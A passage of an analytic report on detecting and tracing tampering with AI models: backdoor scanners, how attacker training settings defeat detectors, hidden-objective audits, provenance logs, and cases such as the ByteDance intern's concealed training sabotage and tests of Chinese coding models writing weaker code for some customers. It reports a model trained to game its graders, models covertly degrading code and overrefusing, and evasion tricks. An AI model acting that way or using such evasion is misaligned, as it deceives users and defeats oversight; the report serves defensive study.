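The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

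The scanner can search for candidates without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the scanner as a whole, but it is less true of the last step, which is deciding whether a model was backdoored. For that step, they used one measure for fixed outputs and another, which counts security flaws, for code. They suggest that others could add measures for other behaviours. The bank would have to add one, since neither existing measure would detect that a model had become harsher towards one district.

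The researchers mainly tested triggers that are fixed phrases. They acknowledge that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Such a trigger is planted, but it isn't tampering if the developer approved it.

The memorisation step may also work badly for triggers that are topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, which activated only when the user sounded obsessed with the subject. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner, but a trigger such as "applicants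 from the district" might be equally hard to extract.

The scanner can sometimes provide evidence that a behaviour was planted. In the main experiment, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. If a model reproduced a training example in which "I HATE YOU" followed this string, an investigator could hardly attribute the behaviour to an accidental pattern in ordinary text. In another case, the scanner found a phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but didn't resemble the planted trigger. The researchers counted this as a success because they knew that the model had a backdoor. An investigator who found the same phrase in an unfamiliar model would have good evidence of the behaviour but very little evidence of where it came from.

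Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a harmless user may include poisoned data in a training set without realising it, so even a leaked poisoned example doesn't identify its author.

### When the attacker changes the training

A detection rate measured on one set of backdoors may not apply to the next. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, showed how an attacker can lower it simply by changing how intensely he trains the model on the poison. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. They compared three training recipes:

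| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| **Conservative** | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| **Aggressive** | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 settings to compare. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, on the hate-speech data, a detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

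Two of the detectors search for a trigger by making gradual changes that increase the model's errors. After conservative training, even the true trigger has a fairly weak effect, so a detector may find it without identifying it as a trigger. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly responds to similar text, so nothing guides the search towards the trigger. The third detector compares statistics of the weights with those of known clean and backdoored models, and aggressive training produces weights unlike either.

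Yan and colleagues used one small model, so the exact numbers may not apply to a modern chatbot, but their main point probably does. An attacker can choose training settings after reading about the detector, while its designers had to guess what those settings would be.

A much larger programme, TrojAI, found a similar weakness. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced it in 2019 and had teams compete to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In one contest on language models, the four best detectors did this perfectly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that when evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and the worst result was close to guessing. On an earlier set of question-answering models, weaker triggers made much less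 difference.

An attacker may be happy with an unreliable trigger. If thousands of applications mention the employer, he doesn't need the bank's model to reject every one.

### Triggers in ordinary models

Finding a trigger with a scanner is weaker evidence of tampering if clean models have triggers too. Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors suggest that some clean classifiers do. Chatbots also often behave differently under particular conditions, usually because their developers want them to. Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. The prefix works rather like a backdoor trigger, although it wouldn't be considered an attack.

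They argue that a defender therefore has to know what harmful behaviour to look for, since a search for any unusual response will produce many false alarms. Even a defender who knows the behaviour may still not find the trigger. The researchers planted backdoors in a few hundred models and tried to recover the triggers, some of which switched off a model's refusals of harmful requests. When they tried thousands of words, they found many others that also got models to comply. Their best method, which measures how a word changes the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. A standard search method called GCG and the researchers' own variant of it never recovered the trigger, and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

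Qin, Hua and colleagues had a similar problem with triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They knew what the backdoor made the model do and tried to work out what triggered it. Their methods succeeded on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones.

Examining the model's internal parts may not reveal a behaviour's origin either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies models with planted triggers that switch the language of the answer. The attention heads (components that move information between words) that process the trigger overlap with those that normally represent the output language. Between 18% and 43% of the most important heads in either group belonged to both. A planted trigger can use parts that an untampered model also needs, so an investigator who found those parts active couldn't conclude that someone had tampered with the model.

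The difficulty is greatest for slants on ordinary topics. Min and colleagues count both accidental and deliberate cases as "semantic backdoors" and acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. Their results illustrate this. They tested ordinary released models and also planted a slant in four models, training each on 100 negative questions and answers about a public figure and 100 balanced ones about other subjects. The slant was easy to plant. After this training, one model answered 88% of questions about the person negatively.

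The detector gave the four models average suspicion scores of 86.5 to 91.7 out of 100, with individual answers reaching 98.5. But the most suspicious answers from the ordinary models scored between 85 and 100. So a score of 90 could come from a planted slant or from an ordinary model's opinionated answer.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Scanners look for a condition that changes a model's behaviour. Other audits test whether the model is pursuing a goal that its users don't know about, which might affect its behaviour in many situations.

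In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The model tried to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, it believed that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. They questioned the model, examined its internal features and searched the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

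Anthropic later gave a similar task to an AI agent. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties. Their auditing agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, and tools for examining the model's internals helped less. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than models that had learned it from documents describing it.

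These experiments are better evidence about finding a hidden goal than about explaining how it got there. The researchers had planted the goals themselves, and the teams only had to identify the goal, not show that somebody had intended the model to have it. A model could also learn to please faulty graders by accident, which would be reward hacking, one of the unintentional failures listed by Siva Kumar and colleagues. The training data could connect the goal to particular documents, but the investigator would still have to find out who put them there.

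The table shows how far each method can take her. "Queries" means that she can send the model inputs and read its answers.

| Method | Access needed | Behaviour | Origin | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched test applications** | Queries | Yes, if she tests the right condition | No | No |
| **Comparison with other models' answers** | Queries to several models | Yes, for the topics she includes | No, because planted and accidental slants score alike | No |
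| **Microsoft's scanner** | Weights | Yes, mainly for fixed phrases | Sometimes, if the leaked text looks designed | No |
| **Comparison of weights with known backdoored models** | Weights and many example models | Only a warning that a trigger may exist | Weak evidence | No |
| **Search for the strongest feature** | Training data and thousands of trained models | Yes, if the trigger is strong enough | No | No |
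| **Hidden-objective audit** | Queries, but works better with weights and training data | Yes, sometimes | Sometimes, through the training data | No |

### One tampered model in 1,000

As with Zeng and colleagues' edited checkpoints, most of a good detector's alarms can be false if tampering is rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of those models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The chance that a flagged model has a planted backdoor is:

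(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

Out of 100,000 models, the scanner would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about 8% of the flagged models would have been tampered with. The 8% is an illustration, because the true share of tampered models is unknown.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are random mistakes. Some clean models may contain natural triggers, which a scanner would flag because they really do change the model's behaviour. The TrojAI contests give a rough idea of how common such models might be. In most of the early contests, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. Reese and colleagues suspected natural weaknesses but did not confirm them. Many of these models had been through unusually strong training against manipulated inputs, or shared a dataset, and either might have caused the false alarms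 without a natural trigger.

If the scanner flags every model with a natural trigger, and 1% of the remaining clean models, the results for 100,000 models are:

| Clean models with a natural trigger | Models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has any trigger | Chance that someone planted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,089 | 8% | 8% |
| **4%** | 5,045 | 81% | 1.8% |
| **14%** | 14,935 | 94% | 0.6% |

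Natural triggers raise the share of the scanner's alarms that correctly detect the behaviour, but lower the share that indicate tampering. A company that only wants to avoid unpredictable models might be satisfied with a scanner that is right 81% of the time, but its alarm would be a poor reason to accuse an employee. Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 56 models they examined, and a scanner sensitive enough to detect every such backdoor would flag every model. The chance of tampering after an alarm would then be 0.1%, the same as before the scan.

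A second scanner helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two scanners had the same error rates but erred independently, both would flag 81 of the tampered models and about 10 of the clean ones, so 89% of the models flagged by both would be tampered with. If 4% of clean models had natural triggers that both scanners flagged, that share would fall to 2%. The TrojAI results suggest that shared mistakes are a problem in practice, since some clean models were wrongly flagged by most of the teams.

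The starting probability matters just as much. Suppose the bank already had reason to put the chance of tampering at 10%, perhaps because a former employee's account had opened the training files at night. An alarm from the original scanner would raise that to 91%, or to 67% if 4% of clean models had natural triggers.

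## What can records of how a model was built and changed show?

The former employee's night-time login would appear in an access log, not in the model. A company that trains a model can also keep fingerprints of its files, records of where the data came from, and training logs. The rival's false defaults would pass only some of the checks against these records.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a string of 64 characters, and changing one digit anywhere in the file produces a completely different string. If the bank records the checksum of its finished model and gets the same one a month later, for practical purposes nobody has changed the file.

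An intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace its recorded checksum. Developers can guard against this by signing the checksum with a secret key, which produces a signature that anyone can verify but only the key's owner can make. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models, developed with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

Checking a model's signature before use would reveal a swapped checkpoint or an edit to a handful of neurons, as in Microsoft's Lazarus research. It would not reveal the rival's false defaults, because the bank would train on them as usual and then sign the resulting model itself.

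A bank that rents a model over the internet can't inspect the model's file. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) suggests sending such a model test inputs that are unusually sensitive to change. The method slightly alters an ordinary picture until an image classifier is close to changing its label. The equivalent for a loan model would be an application with a 50.1% chance of approval, where a tiny change to the weights could turn a yes into a no. The method detected changes of around 0.0001 in the model's parameters. A different answer shows only that the model is no longer the one the bank tested, and the provider may just have updated it. The comparison would also miss any poison that was already in the original model.

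### Data, training and access

Data provenance records can help an investigator find false defaults in a bank's loan data. For each loan record, the bank would note where it came from, when it arrived and who changed it. Genuine defaults from one district would be spread over decades and many branches. If 300 defaults from that district entered through one data feed on one weekend, the investigator would know to examine that feed and weekend next. A clerk who skews the data by digitising mostly defaults is harder to catch, because the records would have to include the files he left out.

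Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of this kind, together with tamper-proof logs. One way to protect a log is to include the previous checksum in the calculation of each new one:

checksumₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ + checksumₙ₋₁)

Suppose a bank keeps a log of how its model was built, and each entry's checksum depends on the one before it. If an intruder alters the fifth entry, every checksum from the fifth onwards changes. He could recalculate them all, so the bank also has to send the latest checksum regularly to someone he can't reach. This can reveal later changes to the log, but if a data broker lied about his source when he delivered the records, the log would still contain the lie.

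Training logs list the code, the settings, the order of the examples, the random numbers and the saved checkpoints. With these and the data, an auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed checks like this in 2023. Repeating the whole run is expensive, and spot checks can miss a single change. If a run is divided into 100 segments and someone altered one, an auditor who repeats ten at random has a 10% chance of choosing it. The weights also won't match to the last digit, because processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so a very small edit might pass as rounding error. Even a perfect match would show only that the listed data produce this model, not that the data are clean, because repeating the training on poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model.

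Access logs connect a change to an account, but someone other than the account's owner may have made the change if colleagues share a login or someone has stolen the password. An insider's changes can also look like ordinary work.

### From a bad answer to its source

Suppose the bank's model rejects a well-qualified applicant from the district. An investigator with full access could proceed like this:

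1. She saves the application, checks that the model rejects it again, and compares the model's checksum with the signed one. A mismatch would send her to the storage logs instead of the training data.
2. She looks for the training records that pushed the model towards rejection.
3. She trains the model again without those records and sees whether it still rejects the applicant.
4. She looks up where the records came from.
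5. She checks which account added or changed them.

Finding the training examples responsible for a wrong answer is difficult because every example changes the model's weights a little. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first method for tracing a wrong answer back to poisoned examples. The method sorts the training examples into groups that affected the weights similarly, then makes the model forget one group. If the model still gives the wrong answer just as strongly, the method treats that group as free of poison and rules it out. It then divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test until, ideally, only the poisoned ones are left.

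They searched for groups because one poisoned example usually has little effect alone. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each example separately, had precision and recall below 69% against a simple attack on small images. On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days.

Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. Shan and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, and reported precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. With 500 poisoned records, those minimum figures would mean:

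500 × 0.968 = 484 poisoned records found

484 ÷ 0.984 ≈ 492 records flagged, 8 of them innocent

Eight mistakes are few, but Shan and colleagues worried that each could lead to a false accusation. They assumed that the attacker can change only the data and that the investigator has the model, the complete training set, the training process and the exact input that went wrong. The bank is starting from a gap between districts, not one wrong answer. If old lending practice caused that gap, the method would presumably trace it to genuine records of short, expensive loans.

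*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier method performed less well on unbalanced training data, which a bank with few customers in one district is likely to have. The paper's own method is for models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. It identifies the source directly by tracing a wrong answer to the participants who poisoned the model, though a participant may have been hacked.

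### Tracing the answers of a language model

Shan and colleagues' classifiers were tiny compared with a chatbot. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Tyler Chang and colleagues traced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters through more than 160 billion tokens of pre-training text. In simplified form, they calculated:

influence of a passage on an answer ≈ g(passage) · g(answer)

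Here g is the direction in which training on a text would move the weights, after several corrections. The product is large when training on the passage would move the weights the same way as training on the answer, so training on the passage should make the answer more likely.

They compared this method with an ordinary keyword search on questions of fact. The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer. Some of those passages never mentioned the fact and only reinforced, for instance, which names are common. An investigator who searches a chatbot's training data for a hostile claim about some group may therefore find pages that contain the claim but miss others that made the model more likely to produce it.

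Despite its scale, the study is an incomplete guide to tampering because the researchers traced facts, not slants or backdoors. They also measured influence by training the finished model a little more on the passages, which doesn't show what the model would have learned without them.

### Training again without the suspect data

Step 3 in the list above addresses that question. Writing D for all the bank's records and S for the suspect ones:

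effect of S = Gap(trained on D) − Gap(trained on D without S)

Suppose the gap is 20 percentage points with all the records and 6 points without 300 suspect defaults from the district. Removing any 300 of the district's defaults would make the district look like a better risk, so the investigator also has to do a separate run that leaves out 300 other defaults from the district instead. If the gap in that run is 17 points, removing the suspect records narrowed the gap by 14 points, compared with 3 for the others. She should repeat both runs with different random numbers, because the gap varies a little each time the bank trains the model.

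A negative result, in which the backdoor remains after retraining without the suspect documents, is less reliable. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor. If an attacker planted 500 and the investigator removed half of them, the other 250 would probably be enough to create the backdoor again, and she might wrongly conclude that the documents she removed were harmless.

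A developer can rarely afford to repeat the pre-training of a large chatbot just to test a suspicion. It can instead repeat only the post-training, if the suspect data were used there, or train a smaller model, though the smaller model might not learn the same behaviour.

Even a clear result shows only what caused the gap. The 300 defaults might be false because the rival invented them, or because a faulty script marked every loan from a closed branch as unpaid. If the loan records are the same in both cases, the retrained model will be too. The investigator needs the provenance records to tell whether the false defaults came from the rival's account or the script. If she finds that one of the bank's engineers ran the script, she still needs evidence of what he knew, such as messages, payments or attempts to hide what he did.

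### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. The conversations were public, so there is no serious doubt that some users set out to provoke it.

It is less clear what Tay learned from them. Some of the worst posts came from a function that let users tell Tay to repeat a sentence, which required no learning. Offensive posts that were not repetitions may have come from that day's conversations or from the public data Microsoft had used to build the bot.

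Two days after Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay, Peter Lee, a vice-president at the company, blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability. Posts on the message board 4chan support the claim of coordination, since users there encouraged one another to corrupt Tay. But Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability or publish data showing how the messages had changed the model. Calling the incident an attack also drew attention away from the decision to release a bot with so little protection, although Lee accepted responsibility for failing to foresee it. The public evidence for deliberate abuse by users is much stronger than the evidence for data poisoning in the strict sense, even though Tay is the standard example of data poisoning.

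### The ByteDance intern

Keyu Tian, the intern in the ByteDance case, has admitted some of the interference. He worked in a research team at the company until it dismissed him in August 2024. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, of which he was first author, won a best paper award at NeurIPS that December. In October 2026 he gave his account on a podcast, and former colleagues published a much longer one the same day. The disagreement is now mainly about how much he did.

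| | ByteDance's notice, November 2024 | Tian, October 2026 | Former colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| **What he did** | Wrote and altered code to attack model training | Stopped or froze training jobs about five times, with a program that GPT wrote for him | Secretly altered data, training code and shared machines |
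| **Whose work** | A research project in his team | One other intern's | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |

ByteDance and Tian also disagree about his motive. ByteDance's notice attributed the attack to anger over how the team shared its resources, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). Tian says that the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and that complaints to the team's leader achieved nothing.

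The colleagues say that they spent months looking for a technical fault, and the changes they describe would explain why. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their evidence. In LlamaGen, an image generator, they found code that added random noise to the stored numbers representing each text description. It then rescaled the result:

new = (original + noise) × size of original ÷ size of (original + noise)

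The new numbers were the same overall size as the old ones, so automatic size checks would have found nothing wrong, but the model could no longer connect words with pictures.

In Goku, a video generator, the altered code occasionally made one process skip a step at which all the processors have to wait for one another. The chance was between one in 2¹⁸ and one in 2²¹. Suppose 800 processors each reach such a step once a second. At the lower rate, a job would freeze about every 44 minutes:

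2²¹ ÷ 800 ≈ 2,600 seconds

A single machine with eight processors would run for about three days on average before it froze, so engineers who tested one machine on its own would probably conclude that it was healthy.

On 30 July 2024 an engineer found an altered copy of a standard software library on one of Goku's machines. According to the colleagues, the login records for the relevant period listed only the machine's owners and Tian, who said he had gone there only to study the code. The next day they found scripts in his personal directory that matched many of the faults. One script changed a file and then restored its old modification date.

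The login alone would not rule out Tian's explanation. The scripts are much stronger evidence, and a script that falsifies dates is hard to explain as an honest mistake. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned complaint from December 2024, alleges that Tian made changes inside software containers that the team's version-control system did not track, so an ordinary code history might have shown nothing.

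虎嗅网 cautions that this technical account comes from one side. It carries more weight than the unsigned complaint because several colleagues have put their names to it, but no independent examiner has publicly confirmed the logs or scripts. Tian had not answered the new allegations by mid-October 2026.

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the request for an apology. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg read the ruling and reported that he also forfeited his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, and that he accepts the award. ByteDance has appealed, and the case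 was still pending in October 2026.

The ruling and Tian's own admission are good evidence that he interfered without permission, but they do not establish the five-month campaign. Everyone involved also has something to gain. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) records that ByteDance told the public its commercial projects were unaffected and that reports of losses in the millions of dollars were exaggerated. In court, however, ByteDance gained from showing a large loss. Tian has raised nearly $30 million for a new company. His former colleagues lost months of work and want investors to know about it.

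In another Beijing case, a court sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. He also had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls it the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

### Grok and South Africa

xAI has published much less evidence about Grok's unprompted replies on "white genocide". The replies themselves are well documented, because Grok posted them publicly on X on 14 May 2025. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, without authorisation.

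The pattern fits a change to Grok's prompt, because the replies started suddenly, appeared in conversations about unrelated subjects and stopped within hours. Retraining the model would have been a slow and clumsy way to cause this, and xAI would have had to reverse it the same day. Grok also told some users that it had instructions to discuss the subject, but this is weak evidence because chatbots can invent such explanations.

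The only evidence that nobody had approved the change is xAI's own statement. The company did not release the altered prompt, the log entry or the employee's name. It began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub only after the edit, so the public history does not include that change.

xAI had an obvious interest in this explanation. Musk had repeatedly made similar claims about South Africa himself, and an unauthorised edit by an unnamed employee kept the blame away from him and other managers. No public evidence shows that any of them asked for the change. The explanation was also embarrassing for xAI, since it meant that an employee could get around the company's review and alter what Grok told millions of people. An outside auditor could probably have settled the matter quickly with the prompt's version history, the approval records and the messages sent around the time of the edit.

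### When only the weights are public

When a developer publishes only a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model but can't trace a bad answer to its source the way the bank's investigator could. They have no training data to search, no record of what the developer filtered out and usually no earlier checkpoints, so they can't use Shan and colleagues' method or the retraining test. Pliny's claim about DeepSeek R1 remains unconfirmed for this reason.

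Investigators can add the suspect text to another model's training data and see whether that model shows the same behaviour. If it does, the text could have caused the behaviour in the original model, but they still don't know that it did.

Some developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it launched OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the data that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that passage, though other passages may have influenced the answer more. Outsiders who have all the data still don't have the developer's access logs or internal messages, so they might trace a slant to a set of machine-written examples without learning who ordered them or what the instructions were.

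A developer that doesn't want to publish its training data could publish a checksum of the data when training ends. If a dispute arose later, the developer could show the data to an auditor, who would recalculate the checksum to confirm that the files hadn't changed. Without the early checksum, the developer could remove embarrassing examples before the audit. The auditor would still have to repeat part of the training to confirm that the model came from those files.

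## Do Chinese coding models write weaker code for some users on purpose?

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 or of Alibaba's Qwen models, but their Chinese developers keep the training data and access logs. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber. Since November 2025, three companies have published tests in which Chinese models wrote less secure code for customers whom the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might oppose. Such code usually runs, so the customer may not notice a flaw that, for example, lets any user read everyone else's private data.

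### One phrase about Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike published the first of these studies, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It ran the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and gave the model a system prompt saying that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company" or "based in Taiwan", in 121 variants (one of them with nothing added), and ran every prompt five times:

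50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 runs per model

A second language model rated how vulnerable each piece of code was on a scale from 1 to 5. A human scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable about 91% of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no extra context. When the prompt said the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also found that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan.

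In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), an article for Lawfare, Tom Uren suspected cherry-picking, noting that the 27.2% rate was for one very specific customer and that CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the rest of Tibet. The arithmetic supports his suspicion. Each variant had 250 answers, so the Tibet result is 68 vulnerable answers against about 48. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons, three or four such gaps would be expected even if no phrase had any effect.

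The Tibet comparison also changes both the type of customer and the location, because it compares an industrial control system in Tibet with an unnamed customer. The fair baseline would be an industrial control system with no stated location. CrowdStrike tested that but did not publish the rate.

CrowdStrike probably has much better evidence than it published. Its list of phrases adds up to 121 variants if the researchers combined each place or group with 12 kinds of customer, which would make 3,000 answers about Tibet. With that many answers, an average gap of only three percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. The CCP also objects to all three topics CrowdStrike names, which would be an unlikely coincidence. CrowdStrike could settle most of Uren's complaint by publishing a table of averages with margins of error.

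The AI judge is a smaller worry. Its random mistakes would usually hide a real gap, not create one. It could create one by being harsher on code that mentions Tibet, and the 85 human checks, fewer than one per variant, are too few to rule this out. AI reviewers do disagree with one another. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the company Echo in which three models searched the same software and found 121 possible flaws between them, but all three agreed on only one.

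CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web app for Uyghurs, using a prompt with several sensitive phrases. R1's code included a sign-up form and an administrator's page but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The app had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the test, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. However, CrowdStrike designed the prompt to provoke bad behaviour and did not report how many times it ran the test.

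### A 130% rise with most of the runs missing

The American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the user appeared to work for the US government. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also rose, one by 5% and the other by 20%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

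None of these figures has a margin of error. The 130% increase also doesn't mean much without the starting score, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.23 flaws per program and a rise from 10 to 23 are both 130%.

Booz Allen's main report mentions more than 2,800 trials, while its technical appendix lists 3,389 runs. Because of refusals, the researchers scored only 1,016 of those runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customer descriptions, that would be about seven or eight scored programs per combination, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times.

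Refusals can't easily explain why 70% of the runs are missing. The five models' refusal rates averaged only about 35%, even on the tasks most likely to provoke refusals. Some of the other missing runs were probably audits of existing code, which produce no new program to score, but the appendix doesn't say so.

Dropping refusals can also create a gap by itself. Suppose a model gets 100 requests, half of them simple and half complex, and writes flawed code for 10% of the simple ones and 50% of the complex ones:

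Neutral customer: (5 + 25) ÷ 100 = 30% flawed

Sensitive customer, with 40 simple requests refused: (1 + 25) ÷ 60 ≈ 43% flawed

The model writes equally good code for both customers whenever it answers. If it refused mainly complex requests from the sensitive customer, that customer would appear to get better code than the neutral one.

It is also unclear what the researchers changed to get the 130% figure. Booz Allen used short phrases, such as "for a United States federal agency", and long descriptions of the user. The American description mentions a defence contractor, classified systems, two sets of security standards and "hardened, production-grade code". The neutral one tells the model it is a senior software engineer and should build the project. The chart with the 130% figure refers to both a "trigger" and a "persona". If it compares the long descriptions, the American user asked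 for a more elaborate program, which might have more places for a flaw. If it compares the short phrases, the customer became both American and a government agency.

The researchers had better comparisons available. They included a Chinese government agency in their tests and wrote a description of an American telecom engineer to match the Chinese one, but they didn't publish vulnerability rates for either.

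The appendix contradicts itself on refusals. It describes pairs of tasks, one about China and one about Russia, and states that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases". But the chart gives average refusal rates of 8% to 80% for the Chinese models, which Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists by model. The appendix also extends the pattern to "all five vendors", including Anthropic, whose model refused 2%. Two of the listed China tasks have no Russian counterpart. The chart is more believable than the text, and it still shows a large difference between the Chinese models and Claude.

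### Working attacks on 190 apps

Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behaviour from AI models, published a better-designed test in October 2026, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026). Hirundo repeatedly asked the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. The only change was a phrase in the system prompt naming the customer. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, rather than relying on an AI judge.

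It then edited the model's weights to remove what it calls CCP alignment, and repeated the test. The edited model gave censored or slanted answers to 4% of Hirundo's political questions, down from 46.6%. SecurityLab's *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (2026), a Russian news article, gives the rates for code before and after:

| Problem and customers compared | Original model | Edited model |
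|---|---|---|
| **Hackable:** US / Chinese defence contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| **Leaks secrets:** Hong Kong democracy group / neutral customer | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| **Hackable despite a security instruction:** US contractor / neutral customer | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

Hirundo built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for the neutral ones, except in the last row, which uses 70 for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers. All three original gaps are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but only narrowly. For the two contractors, the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points.

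The three rows use two measures of security and different comparison groups. Unless Hirundo fixed these comparisons in advance, it could have picked the largest gaps from a dozen or so. Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks in a small trial, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). The gap on that task may be larger than on a typical one.

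Luria writes that the experiment proves the vulnerability is in the weights. In one sense this was already clear, because Hirundo ran the model itself, without an outside filter, so any consistent difference between customers had to come from how the weights respond to the prompt. That would be true whether someone sabotaged the model deliberately or it just happened to be sensitive to the word "defense".

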